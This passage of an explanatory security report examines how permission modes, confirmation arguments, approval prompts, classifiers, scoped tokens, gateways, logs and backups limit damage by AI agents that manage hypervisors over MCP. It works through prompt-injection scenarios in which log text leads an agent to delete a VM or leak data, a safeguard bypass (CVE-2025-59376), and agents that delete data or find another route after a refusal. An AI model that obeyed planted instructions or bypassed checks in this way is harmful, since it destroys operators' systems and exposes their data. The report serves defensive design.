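These rates don't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues made most of the requests vague on purpose, simulated the larger services, and used small or older models. Clarifying questions might be more common with a current model. The effect of an ambiguous target is still large enough to justify naming the machine precisely, and it takes an administrator very little effort to write "VM 105, the test server on the second host" instead of "the old test server".

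### Do human administrators make the same mistakes?

People make all four kinds of error too. In 2017, a GitLab engineer deleted the company's production database after mistaking one server for another, and Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on that incident. In Kiro's case, Amazon likewise argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any tool or with manual work.

The objection is right about much of what went wrong in the four incidents. A person with the PocketOS token could have deleted the same volume, and Grigorev's state file would have been just as dangerous if he had used it himself. The objection is less convincing about why a person would have taken these actions. Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why, understands what "production" means, and tends to stop and ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going.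 This seems plausible, but he offers no measurements, and Railway had an interest in explaining why its API had failed.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* finds 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. According to *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, from the Russian news site РИАМО, the security company searched 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies, and confirmed damage in 137 cases, 65 of them through deleted data. These counts can't establish how often agents cause damage or whether they do so more often than people, because nobody knows how many operations agents completed without trouble in that time, or how many similar accidents people had. Companies also don't publish most accidents, and an agent's mistake makes a better news story than a person's. Cyera sells products for controlling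 agents, which gives it a reason to emphasise the problem.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent caused the damage. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished television season from a production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to human factors and a failed backup, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

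A fair comparison would need several kinds of data:

- **The number of operations.** If an agent made half as many errors per operation as a person but carried out ten times as many operations, it would still cause five times as many errors.
- **Matching conditions.** People and agents would need the same tasks, permissions, time limits and approval rules. An agent that only restarts test machines should look safer than a person who migrates databases.
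- **The size of the loss.** One deleted backup server can outweigh a hundred unnecessary restarts.
- **Near misses.** Errors that a colleague or an access rule stopped show how often each would cause damage without that protection.
- **A rule for shared responsibility.** Grigorev watched the agent propose the fatal command and let it continue, so the accident could count against either of them.

Gao and colleagues could collect some of this by giving their 12 tasks to experienced administrators, which neither they nor Ji and colleagues did. Tian and colleagues measure the share of actions that fall outside the affected part of the system or break an explicit rule, and this measure would work for both agents and administrators. A company could calculate it from its management logs if its agents and administrators used separate accounts.

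## How well do read-only modes, approvals and narrow credentials limit the damage?

A mistaken or malicious request passes through the AI application, the MCP server and the management interface before it changes a virtual machine. An administrator can put a safeguard at each of these points, and its location determines what can bypass it. For example, an attacker who has copied the MCP server's vCenter password can avoid a read-only setting in the server by logging in to vCenter directly, but a read-only role assigned to that account in vCenter would still apply.

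### Permission modes in the server

ISH2YU's VMware MCP has three modes. Each one includes everything the previous one allows:

| Mode | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Read-only (the default) | Inventory, performance counters, events and alarms |
| Write | Power control, creating snapshots, cloning, reconfiguring and migrating guests |
| Destructive | Deleting guests, and reverting to or deleting snapshots |

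The server checks the mode before it sends anything to vCenter, so the model can't delete anything in read-only mode, however it words the call. Making read-only the default also matters, because few people turn it on themselves. About 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, according to a March post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The modes are coarse, however. To let the agent delete old snapshots, an administrator has to choose the destructive mode, which also lets it delete guests. To let it restart a web server, the administrator has to choose the write mode, which also lets it power off or clone any guest the account can reach, including a payroll server.

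The README, as Glama reproduces it, says that the mode protects "against a confused model, not against a compromised one", which slightly understates the protection. The mode also stops a model that is following an attacker's instructions, provided the server's tools are its only route to vCenter. But one of the README's sample configurations stores the mode in the same file as the vCenter password. An agent that can also edit files on the administrator's laptop could change the mode, and the change would take effect the next time the server starts.

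### Confirmation arguments

VMware MCP deletes a guest only if the call includes the argument `confirm=true`. mcp-proxmox requires the same argument for ten operations. According to its README on Glama, the first call returns a warning about the impact, and only a second call with `confirm=true` carries out the action.

The model writes both calls, so the confirmation doesn't show that a person approved the action. It is still useful because it gives the model a second chance to correct a careless mistake, though the README has no figures on how often a model stops at the warning. It does little against prompt injection, because a model that follows an attacker's instruction to delete a guest will probably confirm the deletion too.

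The argument also leaves out several operations that can do serious harm:

| Needs `confirm=true` | Runs on the first call |
|---|---|
| Force-stopping or rebooting a guest | Shutting a guest down cleanly |
| Deleting a guest | Creating, cloning or starting a guest |
| Restoring a backup | Running a command in a guest |
| Deleting a firewall rule | Adding a firewall rule |
| Rolling back or deleting a snapshot | Changing cloud-init login settings |
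| Resizing or migrating a guest, or turning it into a template | Creating a snapshot or a backup |

An agent therefore has to confirm before giving a guest more memory, but not before running a command in the guest, even one that could erase all its files. It could also clone the payroll server, set a new login for the copy, start it and open a port to it, all without confirmation. If the payroll server uses cloud-init, these four calls could give an outsider access to a copy of the payroll data.

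A server can ask a question with the `input_required` result, which goes to the AI application rather than the model. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, IBM and Anthropic, recommends this kind of server-side request in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). A hypervisor server could look up the guest first and ask, "Delete VM 105, named payroll, created on Tuesday?" If the AI application had shown it to a person, that question would probably have exposed the mistake with the reused guest number.

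### A write ban that checked one word

The community project mcp-kubernetes-server has options that forbid write operations and deletions, but a flaw, CVE-2025-59376, let callers bypass them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025), the server checked only the first word of a command to determine whether it was forbidden. A caller could therefore attach a deletion command to a harmless query, and the shell would run both.

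The flaw affects all versions up to 0.1.11, and GitLab's page still listed no fix in May 2026. Its severity score is only 3.7 out of 10 because it was rated as difficult to exploit, with limited effects. That understates the problem for an administrator who gave the server full rights to a cluster and relied on the switch to prevent deletions. With a read-only Kubernetes role, the cluster would have rejected the second command.

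GitLab suggests turning off the server's use of the `kubectl` program, or putting a proxy in front of it that accepts only listed subcommands. The proxy would have to examine the entire command, or it would have the same flaw as the server.

VMware MCP applies its modes to whole tools rather than searching command text for forbidden words, so it can't fail in quite this way. Its modes would still fail if the developer left the mode check out of one tool.

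### What people do with approval prompts

Of the three points, only the AI application lets a person compare a tool call with what they asked for. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends a confirmation prompt for sensitive operations and leaves developers to decide which operations count as sensitive.

The best evidence on how people use these prompts comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This could mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after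 50 or more prompts.

Testers got worse during a session even though the stakes stayed the same, so fatigue or habit seems a better explanation than low stakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Still, an administrator working on a production cluster might be more careful than a tester with nothing to lose, and Anthropic published the tester study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

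Many people also switch approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do (some reports involved both). The Coalition for Secure AI suggests a configuration in which ordinary users can't disable the prompts, though they can still approve them without reading.

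Approval prompts for hypervisor calls are often easier to read than those for shell commands. A prompt with `delete_guest` and the number 120 is fairly clear, although it doesn't show what VM 120 is or whether a backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Prompts for running a command in a guest are hard to read for the same reason as those in coding tools, most of which show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

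Reviewing calls one at a time also hides their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem. The cloned payroll server is an example, since an administrator might reasonably approve each of the four calls. Approving a plan first could help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those plan rejections are surely about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. The application would then have to check that the agent's calls match the plan.

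Refusing an action may not prevent its effect, because agents look for another way to finish the task. If an administrator refuses to let the agent delete a guest, the agent could try to erase the guest's files with a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that users need separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach.

### Automatic review and fewer prompts

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends each tool call to a classifier that blocks calls it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had reviewed, including 800 they had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

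The classifier has also stopped dangerous infrastructure work at Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods and had queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of GPUs from running jobs. But these results may not carry over to a call such as "delete VM 120", because the experiment used obviously dangerous commands, and this call could be dangerous or routine depending on what VM 120 is.

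Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that people review badly, unless the reviewer sees few enough prompts to read each one. In coding, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an 84% drop in Claude Code's prompts when commands inside a sandbox run without approval. The nearest equivalent for a hypervisor is a pool of disposable test guests. The agent could work freely there with a token limited to the pool, and the administrator would see prompts only for other machines.

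### Why tool annotations aren't a safeguard

An AI application could use tool annotations to decide when to ask the user for approval. The protocol defines four hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. If a server gives no hints, the application is supposed to assume the riskiest answer to each, but the maintainers say that applications vary in how strictly they do this.

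A malicious server can label its deletion tool as read-only, and labels can mislead even when the server isn't malicious. VMware MCP annotates its power tool as destructive but allows it in write mode, the middle mode, so the annotation and the mode setting use "destructive" differently. An administrator who sees the word in both the approval rules and the mode setting could easily assume that write mode excludes powering off guests.

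The power tool has one annotation for seven actions, so an application that asks before every destructive call would also ask before switching a guest on, which adds to approval fatigue. It wouldn't ask before cloning a guest, because VMware MCP doesn't mark its clone tool as destructive. This is correct, since cloning only adds a machine, but a clone can still expose everything on the original's disk. None of the four hints covers confidential data. Proposals for such hints were open in March. At that time, according to Model Context Protocol, no AI application showed annotations in its approval prompts.

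Annotations are still useful for convenience. If the administrator trusts the server, an application can skip the approval prompt for a tool labeled read-only. It can safely ask for approval when any server labels a tool "destructive", but it shouldn't skip the prompt because of an unknown server's label.

### Is the vCenter role "the real boundary"?

The VMware MCP README recommends giving the service account few privileges because "vCenter roles are the real boundary". Those roles do limit the worst that can happen. If the account can only reset three web servers, nobody can use it to delete a guest, even if the MCP server has a flaw, the administrator chose the wrong mode or an attacker has stolen the password. The exception is a flaw in the management interface itself, such as those Proxmox disclosed in 2026.

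A vCenter role doesn't prevent misuse of the actions it permits, because vCenter can't distinguish an administrator's request from one that an attacker planted in a log. If the agent keeps finding a log entry with an instruction to restart a web server, it could restart the server repeatedly and leave customers unable to use the website.

A rate limit can reduce this kind of harm. The MCP specification requires servers to rate-limit tool calls but doesn't set a number. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) recommends limits for each user and tool. A limit of one restart per guest per hour would rarely hinder an administrator, but it would apply only to calls that go through the server.

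Administrators can narrow the role further by dividing it between accounts. One MCP server could use a read-only token for everyday questions, and a second, connected only for particular jobs, could use a token with write privileges. In the hosting company example, the agent that compiled the inventory report could not then have stopped VM 102. The division helps much less if both servers are connected in the same session, because the agent can read the attacker's note through one and act on it through the other.

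An expiry date limits how long a stolen token works, but it doesn't prevent damage before then, and an agent can delete a guest within seconds. A token for a one-day migration can sensibly expire that evening. A monitoring server needs a token that lasts longer, or someone to replace it on schedule.

Giving each user a separate token keeps the logs from attributing everyone's requests to one account. It also makes a stolen token easier to replace, since replacing a shared one means updating every employee's settings, as Errico and colleagues point out. On Proxmox VE, each administrator can have a token just for the agent, so the log identifies both the person and the program. A token never exceeds its owner's rights, so an administrator who isn't allowed to delete VM 120 can't get the agent to delete it through their own token.

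### What MCP's authorization rules cover

The protocol's authorization rules cover the connection between an AI application and an HTTP server. A stdio server normally reads its credentials from its settings, so these rules don't protect a token stored on an administrator's laptop.

When a user connects to an MCP server over HTTP, their AI application requests an access token and states which server it is for. The server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, so that someone can't reuse a token the user obtained for their calendar. According to Model Context Protocol, the login service should also issue short-lived tokens, so that a leaked one soon stops working.

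Because MCP forbids token passthrough, the server needs a separate credential for the hypervisor, and MCP doesn't specify what that credential may do. Suppose the server uses root's API token on Proxmox VE, where Alice is only allowed to view VMs. She asks the agent to delete VM 120. The server correctly validates her access token, then deletes the VM as root. The server has followed MCP's token rules, but it is still a confused deputy because it used its own privileges to do something Alice isn't allowed to do.

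The July 2026 revision made the login process safer in several ways, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog:

- If a login response names the service that issued it, the AI application must check the name. This helps prevent a malicious login service from obtaining a code that belongs to another one.
- The application must store its own client credentials separately for each login service and can't reuse them with another.
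- The revision deprecates dynamic client registration, the feature behind the most common type of flaw in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. A deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least a year, so servers can go on offering it.

In the replacement for dynamic registration, an application identifies itself by a web address where it publishes its details, but this alone doesn't stop one program on a user's computer from posing as another.

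These changes don't alter what the root token in Alice's case can do. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends passing the user's identity on through token exchange, in which the MCP server trades the user's token for a new one that the next service accepts. Proxmox VE's API tokens are fixed secrets that don't come from such an exchange, so the MCP server would have to store one for each user. Requests would then carry the right identity, but anyone who broke into the server could take all the tokens.

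The server can also enforce Alice's limits itself by listing only the tools she may use. Like a permission mode, this works only if the server has no flaws and the token stays secret.

### One unwanted request against four tokens

Suppose text in a log file leads an AI agent using mcp-proxmox to run a command in VM 120 and then delete the VM. VM 120 has a working guest agent, and the AI application sends every call without asking the user for approval. The AI agent runs the command first because the VM must be running for that. It then force-stops the VM, since mcp-proxmox deletes only stopped VMs, and deletes it, supplying `confirm=true` for both the stop and the deletion.

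| Token | Command in VM 120 | Deletion of VM 120 | What stops the request | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root's, without privilege separation | Runs | Succeeds | Nothing | None |
| The 15 listed privileges on all machines | Runs on Proxmox VE 8, refused on version 9 | Succeeds | Proxmox VE 9 stops the command; nothing stops the deletion | Backups and some network settings; on version 9, also commands in guests |
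| Restart rights on VM 101 only | Refused | Refused | Proxmox VE, because the token has no role on VM 120 | Everything except viewing and controlling the power of VM 101 |
| Read-only access to all machines | Refused | Refused | Proxmox VE, because the role allows no changes | All changes, including restarts |

In this case, a token limited to the 15 privileges offers little more protection than root's token. The list happens to omit `VM.Backup`, so the limited token normally can't delete the backups of VM 120, while root's token can delete any backup that Proxmox VE manages.

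An attacker with restart rights on VM 101 could still switch that guest off. Even an agent with read-only access could collect the configuration of every guest and send it out through another connected server.

If the AI application required approval, the administrator would get separate prompts for the command, the stop and the deletion, whichever token the server used. With root's token, those prompts would be the only real protection. A read-only mode in the server could also block the request, but mcp-proxmox's README doesn't describe one.

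The second and third tokens differ widely in what they allow, and many administrators will want something between them. They could grant the listed guest privileges on a pool of test machines and read-only access to the rest. If VM 120 is outside the pool, Proxmox VE would then refuse both parts of the request. The agent could still create, change and delete test machines, but the administrator would have to make other changes by hand or connect another token for them.

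### Gateways

A gateway is a program that runs between AI applications and MCP servers and can check, block and record calls. A company with several servers can use a gateway to apply the same rules to all of them. Errico and colleagues recommend a list of allowed tools for each role, so a support employee might see only the tools for viewing guests. If a server update adds a tool, the gateway blocks that tool until an administrator has reviewed it.

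The July 2026 revision allows finer rules. A server's developer can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header. If the developer of a restart tool marks the VM number this way, a gateway can allow the tool for VM 101 and block it for VM 102 without parsing the message. This works only over HTTP and only if the developer has marked the parameter.

A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. An agent with command-line access on a laptop can bypass the gateway if it finds a hypervisor token there. The company therefore has to keep the token on the MCP server's machine and use network rules to block laptops from reaching the management interface.

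Errico and colleagues write that no single control fully mitigates any of the threats they describe. They haven't benchmarked their proposals, and they work for the companies Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, so their paper is more useful as a list of sensible measures than as evidence of how well those measures work.

### Isolating the server process

Isolating an MCP server mainly protects other things, such as the user's files, from the server. Errico and colleagues recommend running every server in a container or a virtual machine with a read-only file system, no credentials from the host, and access only to approved network addresses. For most of its work, an MCP server for a hypervisor needs access only to the address of the management interface.

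The Coalition for Secure AI warns against relying on a container as a strong security boundary. It suggests adding a stronger sandbox such as Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine.

If the MCP server runs as a guest on the platform it manages, the administrator should also exclude that guest from the agent's role. Otherwise the agent could stop its own server, or clone it along with the stored token. The same applies to a gateway or a log server on that platform.

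### Logs

Logs can show what happened and which request caused it, but they don't prevent a deletion. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that both the AI application and the server record the tool the model used, its parameters and the prompt that led to the call. Errico and colleagues also recommend recording the user's identity, the time and the tool's full response. In the VM 120 example, the response containing the log entry would be the most important record, because it would show where the instruction came from.

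Matching records from different systems takes some work. The July 2026 revision documents a standard way to attach a trace identifier to each request, so that the AI application, the gateway and the server can all record the same one. If the management interface doesn't record the identifier, an investigator has to match its entries by account and time, which is much easier when the agent has its own token.

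Someone who gains control of a log can delete evidence from it. Errico and colleagues propose chaining the entries with cryptographic hashes, which makes later changes detectable. Sending a copy to a machine that the agent's account can't reach is simpler and also preserves the entries. Read access to the logs needs to be restricted too, because the tool responses they record can include passwords and customer data.

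*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that a full log reveals a harmful sequence of actions only to a reviewer willing to reconstruct it. An alert on a few rare events, such as a deletion or a new login setting, is more likely to reach someone in time.

### Backups the credential can't delete

If every other safeguard fails, a backup can restore the guest, but only if the agent's credential can't delete the backup. On Proxmox VE, the privileges an agent needs to make backups normally let it delete them too.

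The simplest solution is to leave backups to a scheduled job under another account and give the agent's token no rights on the backup storage. The agent then can't make a fresh backup just before a risky change, though it can take a snapshot. An administrator who wants the agent to make backups needs a separate backup server that blocks deletions for a set retention period, and the agent shouldn't have a login on that server.

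Backups have to be kept for longer than it takes to notice the damage. People notice a deleted web server within minutes, but if an agent deletes an archive that the company opens once a quarter, a backup kept for 30 days may be gone before anyone looks for the archive. Even when every backup and restore succeeds, a company that backs up nightly can lose up to a day of data.

If the command in VM 120 sent customer records to an attacker, restoring the guest from a backup can't undo the disclosure. Only a safeguard that acts before the command runs can prevent it. In the four cases above, where nobody reviewed the calls, the only safeguard that did so was the token's lack of privileges.
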